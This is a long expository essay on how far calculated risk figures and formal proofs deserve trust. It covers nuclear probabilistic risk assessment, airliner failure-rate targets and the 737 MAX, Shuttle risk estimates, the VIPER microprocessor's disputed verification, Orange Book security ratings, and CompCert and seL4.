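Rasmussen's team had identified this kind of accident as a major part of the risk. They had discussed a relief valve that failed to close, estimated from actual experience how often this would happen, and noted that operators would have to act to prevent a melt. The President's Commission on The Accident at Three Mile Island's *Technical Staff Analysis Reports Summary* criticized the NRC and the industry for still concentrating on very large pipe breaks, and reported that the NRC had taken the study as an affirmation of its good regulatory work. The overall risk figure had carried great authority despite having the weakest support, while little attention had gone to the ranking of accidents, which the Lewis panel thought the agency should use far more.

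The study was a little less predictive than it looks in hindsight. It did not include the sequence of events at Three Mile Island, where operators turned off equipment they needed, and that plant's design differed from Surry's.

The accident was weak evidence of whether the overall figure had been right. The investigators calculated that the chance of an accident within the first 400 reactor-years of American operation was 13% on the study's best estimates and 80% on its upper-bound estimates. The accident rates behind those percentages differ by a factor of about 12. One accident fits the higher rate better, but it doesn't rule out the lower one.

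### Risk assessment returns to regulation

In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for students, Wellock writes that PRA was dead "for two months". After the accident, official inquiries called for more of it. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) describes its return. A state-of-the-art review in 1984 estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 10,000 reactor-years, but said there was too little data to check the estimate directly. It put the uncertainty at about a factor of ten for accidents that began inside the plant, and 10 to 30 for those that began with earthquakes, fires or floods.

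Analysts also gathered evidence by studying near misses. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the NRC screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 that were significant for the risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. Near misses happen often enough to show which paths to a melt are real, though analysts still have to estimate how close each event came to one.

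In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, including one that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of accidental death. If that existing risk is taken from the Reactor Safety Study's table, which gives one in 1,600 a year for all accidents, the limit is about one in 1.6 million a year. That is about 3,000 times the table's figure for reactor accidents, one in 5 billion, so a plant could be far riskier than the summary's estimate and still meet the goal.

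The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also redid the study. The new assessment, NUREG-1150, covered five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom. The Lewis panel had thought the original study's peer review inadequate. This time the commission published a draft in 1987, revised it substantially after public comment and peer review, and put the second version through two more peer reviews. The final version, in 1990, estimated the chance of a core melt at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant per year.

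Under a 1995 policy statement, staff were to use probabilistic risk assessment more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. It was to be used alongside the older engineering rules and in support of defence in depth, the principle that safety should not depend on any single layer of protection. In the 1960s, General Electric had argued that very reliable emergency cooling should allow less demanding containment. The Atomic Energy Commission relaxed its containment rules but refused the full exchange. At Three Mile Island, the operators switched off the emergency cooling, the layer General Electric had wanted to rely on more heavily.

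Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, sets out how a plant's operator can use PRA to justify a change to its licence. The operator estimates how much the change would raise the yearly chance of core damage. The guide treats an increase below one in a million as very small, and allows an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance stays below one in 10,000. The guide mostly uses PRA to compare the plant's risk with and without the change, but its limits are absolute numbers, and an operator whose model omits a shared cause of failures could underestimate the increase. The guide therefore also requires the change to preserve defence in depth and safety margins.

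### The AP1000 and the case against the total

Downer and Ramana (2020) argue in *Empires built on sand* that no calculation can support the accident rates claimed for modern reactors. These reactors have no service record like that of airliners to check such rates against, so experts have to infer them from their understanding of how the plant works. Anyone who claims one failure in a million years is therefore claiming that this understanding is almost perfect. Anything the engineers misunderstand can also make the reactor less safe, since they used the same knowledge to design it.

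The example is the Westinghouse AP1000 reactor, which the NRC first certified in 2005. Westinghouse calculated that the core would melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years ($4.2 \times 10^{-7}$ a year) and that a large release of radioactivity would occur once in 27 million. If normal cooling fails, valves release water from a tank in the roof onto the steel containment vessel. Air flowing in through openings in the surrounding concrete building carries the heat away, so the system needs no outside electricity while the water lasts.

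Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive, objected that the openings would let radioactivity escape if the steel vessel leaked, and that damp air might corrode the steel. Westinghouse answered that routine inspections would catch corrosion in time, and the NRC agreed. Gundersen replied with cases in which inspections had not caught corrosion in time, including the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, where it had gone through the metal of the containment vessel before anyone found it in 2009.

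A second challenge came from John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked at the NRC since 1974 and who filed a formal objection about the concrete building. About 60% of its walls would consist of a module that had failed a standard test and was more brittle than the industry code allowed. Westinghouse's facilities could not complete another of the code's tests, so it used computer simulations instead. The NRC's managers replied that the code's writers had not designed the tests for such modules, that the code was not mandatory, and that the simulations included cautious margins. Ma answered that nobody could tell which margins were cautious without knowing what the missing test was meant to show. The NRC let the certification stand.

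Downer and Ramana say the AP1000 may well be safer than other reactors, but they object to the precision of Westinghouse's estimate of $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$ core melts a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the judgments behind the estimate is wrong, and that the true rate would then be one core melt in 10,000 years. That possibility alone contributes $0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$ a year, more than twice Westinghouse's figure. Anyone who quotes $4.2 \times 10^{-7}$ as the actual risk therefore has to be much more than 99% sure of the model.

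The historical evidence is weaker than they suggest. They write that catastrophic accidents have been orders of magnitude more frequent than official assessments predicted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with three or five core melts, depending on whether the three at Fukushima in Japan count as one. That is one melt in about 4,000 to 7,000 reactor-years, which is hundreds of times a claimed rate of one in a million but only about three or four times Rasmussen's one in 17,000. The reactors that melted were also older designs, so the record does not directly test the AP1000's figure, and a few more decades of operation will not test it either.

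Downer and Ramana also cite the Lewis panel in support, quoting its phrase "conceptually impossible". The panel used the phrase to describe a complete list of accident sequences, but went on to say that it was enough to show, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions were small. It also recommended wider use of the method.

Defenders of PRA can point to the weaknesses it has found. The original study exposed one at Surry, and a change in inspections there made one of the main accidents 20 times less likely. Later assessments led to cheap changes in procedures and minor changes in design at other plants. These improvements didn't depend on the total risk estimate being right. Downer and Ramana accept that the NRC's own experts privately prefer to use PRA for comparing designs.

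Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens when officials have to say whether a reactor is safe enough, which they cannot determine from a ranking. In 2011 the operator of Vermont Yankee, an ageing reactor similar to those at Fukushima, sued the state of Vermont, which wanted to close the reactor on safety grounds. An appeals court ruled in 2013 that only the NRC could judge reactor safety. The NRC's 2004 guidelines on talking to the public advise staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee", because they contribute to public outrage.

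## Why aircraft failure rates that no test can show are believed

Airliners have to meet even lower calculated accident rates than reactors do. To sell one in the United States, a company must convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that any system failure capable of destroying the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion ($10^9$) flight hours, a rate too low for any test to establish.

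### Where the billion came from

British officials worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's current guidance, describes how they did it. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. All such failures together should therefore cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

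$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

Regulators assumed, without counting, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Together these were permitted to cause about one catastrophe per ten million flight hours. *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by E. Lloyd and W. Tye quoted in Ladkin's *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (2024), applies this rate to 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. A catastrophic system failure would be expected about once in 30 years, which Lloyd and Tye thought close to "virtually never". Fleets have since grown, and at the same rate 5,000 aircraft would have about three such accidents every two years.

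The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. The acceptable rate depends on how bad the failure would be:

| Class of failure | Effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margins | about $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margins, or much more work for the crew | about $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about $10^{-7}$ |
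| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ |

A separate rule forbids any design in which one failure alone can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA also tells manufacturers that a calculated probability of $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

### Why testing cannot reach it

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three. Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running day and night, engineers would still wait 114 years,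 on average, to see one failure. Test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

Engineers can also fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program. The fitted trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

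Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for $t$ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another $s$ hours is then

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion. An engineer who is much more confident than that must be relying on something other than the test.

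### How redundancy supplies the missing zeros

Manufacturers get most of the reliability they claim by duplicating parts and multiplying the parts' chances of failure, as reactor analysts do with pumps. If a component has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, which a laboratory can measure, the chance that three independent ones all fail is one in a trillion. People disagree about whether the parts really fail independently, but hardly anybody disputes that duplication makes aircraft safer.

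Butler and Finelli show how much a system's estimated failure rate depends on whether its programs' errors are independent. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second on a command to an aircraft's controls, and each program is wrong once in a million commands. If their errors are independent, the system fails about once in 90 million hours. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the system's chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

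Testing doesn't reveal whether the programs fail independently. In another example, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If they assumed independence, their calculated failure rate would be about 300 times too low. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by having 27 versions of one program written and running them on a million inputs. They found far more shared errors than independence would allow. Those programs were much less reliable than flight software, so the experiment shows that separate teams can make the same mistakes, but not how often they do so in an aircraft.

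Independence can break down in hardware too, as Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, illustrates:

- In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had glided out of the ash.
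- Mechanics refitted the oil lines on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 without the rings that stop leaks, and more than one engine failed in flight.
- In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems.

Extra parts can even add to the danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines the chance of disaster is 2.8%, but with four it is 3.9%, because more engines can explode. Boeing used a version of this argument, with very different probabilities, to support giving its 777 only two engines.

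### Why airliners are safe anyway

Downer finds that the service record of most modern airliners agrees with their certification figures, although these objections suggest that such figures should often be badly wrong. At Lloyd and Tye's rate of use, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft flies 15 million hours a year, so two years without a catastrophic system failure would support the target of one in 10 million hours for all such failures together. Confirming the $10^{-9}$ limit for a single kind of failure would take the same fleet 200 years. The record can therefore support the target for the aircraft as a whole, but not most of the separate calculations in its safety assessment.

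Downer argues that regulators judge a new airliner by how earlier aircraft performed and satisfy themselves that the changes will not make things worse, although their paperwork is written as if they predicted its reliability from tests and models. On this account, people credit the calculations with safety that came mostly from experience. Relying on experience works because manufacturers build thousands of nearly identical aircraft, which operators often fly for more than 20 hours a day, and because they change the design slowly. Manufacturers waited until military aircraft had used computer-controlled flight and composite materials for decades before adopting them, although both promised large savings in weight and fuel. The industry also investigates its accidents at great expense. Airliners have rounded windows because two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1954 after cracks spread from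 the corners of squarish openings in their cabins, a failure that pressure tests had not predicted.

The FAA's reason for keeping the Concorde numbers partly supports this view. The agency says it has left them unchanged because service has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable, but it credits that safety to fail-safe design and to using calculation alongside engineering judgment. The service record cannot easily show how much calculation contributed, since every airliner has had both the calculations and the decades of learning. Calculation may also help indirectly, by making engineers search for ways a design could fail.

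Concorde comes nearest to a test of the calculations, because its design was radically new and engineers had little relevant experience to draw on. It made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer counts this as a rate ten times worse than that of ordinary jets. The evidence is thin, because one crash in 50,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 9,000 and one in 2 million, and until that crash Concorde's fatal crash rate was zero.

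### The Boeing 737 MAX

If safety depends on building new aircraft much like old ones, somebody has to judge how alike they are. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer observes that regulators could never define exactly what counted as a "light modification" or which components were critical. Manufacturers stood to gain or lose a lot of money from those judgments.

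The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, was Boeing's update of a 1960s design. Boeing was competing with Airbus on fuel consumption. Southwest Airlines spent $4.6 billion on fuel for its 737s in 2018, according to RealKM's *The many human errors that brought down the 737 Max*, so a 1% saving would have been worth $46 million a year to that airline. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To make it feel like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

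The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The acceptable rate was therefore about one in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the rate for a catastrophic failure, and the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Under the FAA guidance then in force, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), however, designers were to assume that any single part could fail and that the aircraft should still be able to land safely. Boeing answered that the pilots would notice the movement and correct it within seconds.

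The fault-tree arithmetic could not check this assumption about people. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put numbers on flight crew errors. The Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. A House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The pilots who would fly the aircraft did not know any of this. According to Communications of the ACM, Boeing treated them as the backup for MCAS but did not explain in the operations manual how it worked or how little time they would have. Presenting the MAX as a small upgrade spared airlines the cost of simulator training and spared Boeing detailed scrutiny.

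On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Boeing initially focused on the airline's maintenance and suggested that the pilots were at fault, according to MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024). On 6 November it sent operators a bulletin about the hazard, and the next day the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. In December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a software fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope. A failure that met the $10^{-9}$ limit would take 15 billion flight hours to cause that many. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading. The two accidents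 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's weak oversight. Oversight was weak partly because the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer 2009) had described this delegation years earlier. The number of these deputies per FAA certification employee rose from about three in 1980 to 11 in 1992. Delegation was heaviest for the newest computer systems, because the agency's staff did not know them well enough to judge them. The FAA cannot simply take the work back, because the people building a new system usually understand it best.

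The MAX is poor evidence about whether $10^{-9}$ calculations are sound, because Boeing's classification meant that the company never had to make one for MCAS. It is better evidence for Downer's view of where the authority comes from. The good record of earlier 737s helped make the new aircraft seem well understood, although MCAS had no record on them. However, Downer calls the design failings avoidable. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it would have had to change the design, so the existing rules were adequate if applied honestly.

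In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance does so. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule published the same week, deals mainly with hidden faults that become catastrophic when something else fails. An industry working group had recommended consistent rules for such faults in 2010.

### The Space Shuttle

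The Shuttle had neither a large fleet nor a long line of similar predecessors. Challenger broke up in 1986, on the program's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

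The 24 successful Shuttle flights before Challenger could support only an upper bound of about 12% on the failure rate per flight. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier launches of other rockets, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought that special care might get the rate for a mature rocket to just under 1 in 100. NASA's officials treated the need for safety as evidence that the Shuttle was safe, replying that these figures did not apply because it carried people and so its chance of success had to be very close to 1.

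NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two Shuttles in that many flights was about 39% by the engineers' figure and about one in a million by the managers'.

NASA also drew the wrong lesson from its near misses. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints on several flights before the rings failed on Challenger. In one case it had burned a third of the way through a ring, which managers described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. Foam from the fuel tank had likewise struck Shuttles on many flights before a piece broke open Columbia's wing, and managers had come to treat the damage as routine repair work.

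## What "verified" meant for a microprocessor and for secure computers

No test can show that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours, so in the 1980s some engineers hoped to prove their computers correct instead. Failure statistics seemed especially unsuited to software. In *The VIPER Microprocessor*, Kershaw (1987) asked how a software error could be a random event when it had been there from the start.

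John Kershaw led a project at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, to design a processor simple enough to prove correct. By 1983 his colleague John Cullyer had helped analyse real military software. According to a press account in RISKS Digest (1988), an online forum on computer hazards, Cullyer's team "got quite a shock" at the mistakes in the software the ministry had received. Some of the problems came from the microprocessors.

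The new chip was called VIPER, for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. Its designers intended it for aircraft, nuclear reactors and other systems where a malfunction could kill. They left out interrupts, the signals that break into a running program, because these make a program's behaviour harder to analyse. VIPER also stopped when a sum was too large to store, whereas a conventional processor sets a warning flag and carries on.

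### Four descriptions of one chip

The designers described VIPER at four levels:

1. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the registers, the processor's small internal stores.
2. The major-state level splits each instruction into steps, such as fetching it and doing the arithmetic.
3. The block level describes the processor's main units, such as the arithmetic unit, and how they connect.
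4. The gate level is the circuit that the manufacturers built.

A chain of proofs from the gate level to the top level would show that the circuit, as described, carries out every instruction correctly. NASA commissioned two verification specialists, Brock and Hunt, to review that chain. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991), they found only one of the proofs complete.

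| Link | Work done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top level and major state | Cullyer's proof by hand, then a machine-checked proof by Cohn | Complete in 1987, after errors in the major-state description had invalidated the hand proof |
| Top level and block level | Machine-checked analysis by Cohn | Final comparison never finished |
| Block level and gates | Simulation by RSRE with selected inputs | No proof that the inputs covered every case |

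The complete proof took Avra Cohn, at Cambridge University, six months and more than a million inference steps. It established little about the chip, because both descriptions used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so she never had to examine what that unit did. The proof was also no longer part of the chain of proofs once she decided to compare the block level directly with the top level.

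For that comparison, Cohn worked out what the block-level machine would do for every type of instruction, but she still had to show that the results matched the top-level description. For addition, the top-level description computes a 34-bit sum and cuts it to 32 bits, while the block-level description cuts down a 33-bit sum. The two results are almost certainly equal, but whether the descriptions matched was much less clear for other arithmetic operations. The work stopped there because money was limited and nobody had yet developed the theory of bit strings that her proof tool needed. RSRE's designers inspected the results and found no obvious errors.

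RSRE checked the gates by a method it called intelligent exhaustion. An arithmetic unit that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, too many to try. But an AND gate gives 0 whenever either input is 0, so one simulation with one input set to 0 and the other marked "unknown" covers two cases. RSRE ran more than 6,000 such patterns and found errors in early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. But nobody proved that the patterns covered every case. The method could not handle the whole arithmetic unit either, so RSRE checked it in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the assembled unit.

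Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". Hunt had designed a rival processor to be verified, so he had some stake in the comparison, but Cohn had already reached a similar conclusion about her own work. In a foreword to the review, Kershaw accepted that the proof was incomplete. He added that in August 1989 RSRE had repeated the gate-level check with a better tool, which confirmed the latest version of the chip except for some circuits with too many inputs to analyse.

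### Errors and assumptions in the models

Cohn reported errors in both the top-level and the major-state descriptions. One error was that the check for illegal instructions used the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched. None of these errors appeared in the manufactured chips. This weakened the case for the proofs, because a proof about a description that the manufacturers did not use is weak evidence about the chips they made. Manufacturers were already building the chips when she began, and they seem to have worked from different design documents.

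She made a mistake of her own when she turned RSRE's block diagram into logic, swapping the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from the faulty version and found the error much later, during an unsystematic inspection.

The analysis also assumed that nobody reset the processor in the middle of an instruction, that the memory always answered in time, and that no error signal was present. The top level did not describe mid-instruction resets, late memory responses or error signals, so no proof against it could show that VIPER handled them properly, even though halting when memory fails was one of the processor's safety features. The top level also did not define signed numbers, so a programmer could not have used it to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds −2 and 5.

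Such assumptions appear explicitly in a theorem, but Cohn warned that advertisements easily leave them out. She quoted promotional material in which the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification, and wrote that this could be called a false claim. Kershaw's report of November 1987 had likewise stated that formal techniques "have shown that the design implies the top-level specification". Cohn thought such advertising claims could have catastrophic results if people took them to mean that the design could not fail. She wanted anyone who called a system verified to state the level of the models, the behaviour they omitted and the conditions they assumed, but she did not want less verification.

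### The claim reaches customers and Parliament

The ministry licensed Charter Technologies, a Worcester company, to sell software and equipment for VIPER. Charter's publicity in December 1987 promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". In April 1988 a defence minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to go into critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). In May 1988 RSRE received a report from Cohn describing the unfinished work, but Charter later said it did not see her findings until mid-1989.

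By then the Australian company Teknis was designing a railway signalling and level-crossing system around the chip, a A$12 million project. In July 1990 *Computer Weekly* reported that Teknis was threatening legal action against the ministry and Charter (article forwarded in Windley, 1990, *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*). The manufacturer Marconi had asked for a meeting to discuss what anyone could guarantee about VIPER, but the ministry had cancelled it. Marconi had seen neither Cohn's report nor the NASA review. The ministry answered that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words" used to describe VIPER's dependability.

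In January 1991 Charter issued a writ alleging that the ministry had misrepresented the chip, whose design had not been proved, and so wasted the company's money and time. *The Independent*, reprinted in RISKS Digest (1991), reported that the ministry had required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May, with liquidation set for 4 June. Its managing director blamed the closure on losses from VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew other contracts. Charter dropped the case, so no court ruled on whether the word "proof" had been a misrepresentation.

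On 23 May 1991 the minister Kenneth Carlisle told the MP Tam Dalyell that there was "debate among theoreticians" about how far VIPER had been proved, that nobody had found an error in its design, and that it had been verified by the best methods available (Hansard, 1991). His department considered it the best available microprocessor design for civil and military safety-critical uses, though none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it. When Dalyell asked again in June, the minister had nothing to add.

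As far as anyone knew, the statement about errors was true of the chips, but Cohn had found errors in the specifications that the claim of proof depended on. It was also doubtful that RSRE had used the best methods. Brock and Hunt pointed to the FM8502, a processor whose developers had checked every proof, from the gates up to a high-level programming language, in a single logical system.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *The fangs of the VIPER* (1991) that the controversy reveals a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". That disagreement explains part of the controversy, since exhaustive simulation of a small circuit is arguably as good as a deduction. But VIPER had not been proved in either sense, because the simulation was not shown to be exhaustive and the comparison of the arithmetic was unfinished. The ministry knew of no chip that had failed, so this is a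 case of excess authority without an accident. By 1991 the railway had gone so far with VIPER that it would have had difficulty switching.

### The Orange Book and its top class

While RSRE was starting work on VIPER, the US Department of Defense was deciding how much proof of security to demand for computers that hold military secrets. Since the 1960s, people with different security clearances had been able to share one machine. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that teams hired to break into these systems always seemed to succeed, even after millions of dollars had been spent on repairs. A failed attempt would have shown only that the team lacked skill or imagination. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, therefore wanted a mathematical model of security and a small program, called a security kernel, that would check every request for data against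 the model.

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula at the Mitre Corporation developed the most influential security model. Its two main rules are that nobody may read a file above their clearance, and that no program reading a secret file may write to a less secret one. The second rule stops a Trojan horse, a program that does a useful job while secretly copying classified data into a file anyone can open.

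The department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, circulated as a final draft in 1983 and came out in definitive form in 1985. It sorted systems into four divisions, from D, with little or no protection, up to A. For the top class, A1, a developer had to use an approved automated tool to show that the system's specification was consistent with the security model. A1 required this design proof but not code proof, which shows that the program people run matches the specification.

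A 1979 Mitre proposal had included code proof in its upper levels, but officials came to doubt that anyone could do it for a program as large as a kernel. Experience with one verification tool suggested that a trained specialist could verify two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines. At that speed, proving its code would have taken one specialist about 7 to 20 years, and another 10,000 lines of trusted software lay outside the kernel. Officials expected to add an A2 class for code proof once it became practical, but they never did.

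Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading automated theorem provers, attacked the standard in 1985. They argued that a verified design should not be trusted until someone shows that the running program implements it. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code and another wrote the specification, and called the result a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a security researcher at SRI International, defended design proof. He said that vendors would be three or four versions further on by the time anyone had proved a whole system, and that code proofs were "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He thought effort brought benefits soonest when it exposed a bad design.

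Experience at the System Development Corporation gives each side some support. On a military network called Autodin II, the code changed faster than the formal specification, and staff ended up writing the specification from the code. A proof about such a specification cannot expose design mistakes copied into it from the code. On Blacker, a later set of network security devices, the company taught its programmers the formal notation and had its mathematicians check the design documents and code, which uncovered problems early. Blacker earned its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. Design proof was useful when the same people also read the code, but a buyer could not tell from an A1 rating how closely they had read it.

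### What the security model left out

The Bell–LaPadula model covered files but not every way of passing information. Suppose a program with access to top-secret data and an uncleared program can both open the same unclassified file. The computer blocks changes to a file while another program is reading it. The top-secret program can therefore signal a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone, and the uncleared program receives the signal by checking whether it can write to the file. Neither program breaks the model's rules. Engineers call this a covert channel, and found that they could slow such channels down but not remove them all without badly hurting performance.

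In 1985 John McLean, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary "System Z" that answers every request by downgrading all its files and users to the lowest security level. He claimed that the model's main theorem could be proved for this plainly insecure system. When MacKenzie and Pottinger wrote, specialists still disputed whether this refuted the model.

A1 ratings never gained much authority in the market. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP systems and did not break even. When it rebuilt the system for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over the class below, so the company gave up formal proof. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a kernel that its developers believed could reach A1, but cancelled it before release. Export controls would have restricted sales, and customers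 had moved from shared computers to workstations. Government buyers would ask for strong security and then waive the requirement. The Orange Book was far more exact than VIPER's advertisements about what had to be proved, but few buyers would pay for a system that met its A1 requirements.

### CompCert and seL4

Some later proofs did support the claims people made for them. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written in a large subset of the C programming language into machine code. Its developers proved that the main stages of translation preserve what a program does.

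In a 2011 study, researchers tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. This method could have missed an error that every compiler shared, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They found errors in all 11 compilers and reported 325 in total.

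CompCert's errors lay outside the proof or in its assumptions. Six made compiled programs produce wrong results, and all six came from an early stage of translation that nobody had verified. One caused a compiled program to treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two more errors arose because the proof's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, a separate program, rejected the faulty code. The testers found no errors in the verified middle stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. After they reported the six errors, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the steps that had caused them. The testers then spent about six years of processor time on the version under development in early 2011 without finding a wrong result.

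Testing found errors only in the unproved parts of CompCert, which is good evidence that the proof kept them out of the rest. Regehr, one of the testers, notes that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the x86 processor are right. In a discussion of certifying compilers by random testing, he also points out that CompCert does not accept all the C that Csmith generates by default.

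The other example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system core reduced to the functions that everything else depends on. Its developers proved that the code matched the specification, which the Orange Book had treated as impractical. Gernot Heiser, one of the developers, reports in his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that seL4 has about 8,500 lines of code, 4,900 lines of specification and 165,000 lines of hand-written proof. The verification took 11 person-years, not counting reusable libraries of proofs.

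That is about three lines of code per working day, no faster than in the early 1980s. Heiser would object to the comparison, because the effort a proof takes depends more on what it proves than on the length of the code. In his example, a sorting function's specification requires only a sorted list of the right length, so a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. Ruling this out takes a longer specification and a longer proof, although the code does not change. Research on hand-guided proofs has found that their size grows with the square of the size of the statement, so doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work. The word "verified" alone is therefore as uninformative about seL4 as it was about VIPER, and a buyer has to ask for the specification.

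Heiser says the kernel cannot guarantee that programs sharing a processor won't leak information through small differences in timing, a modern form of the covert channel. The GoFetch attack showed that a feature of Apple's M1 chip, which loads data before a program requests it, could reveal secret encryption keys. Heiser's group found that a kernel can close many such channels by dividing the processor's memory caches between programs. It cannot close all of them on contemporary processors, which have no way to clear every trace that a program leaves behind. Researchers at ETH Zurich added an instruction that clears these traces to an open-source processor, with little effort or overhead.

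## Proofs in encryption standards and in census privacy

Encryption schemes also come with claims of proof, but these proofs work differently from those for VIPER and seL4, which compared a design with its specification. Cryptographers prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard, such as factoring a very large number. They call this conditional proof a reduction. Nobody can yet prove outright that a practical public-key scheme, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the key's owner can read it, is hard to break. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

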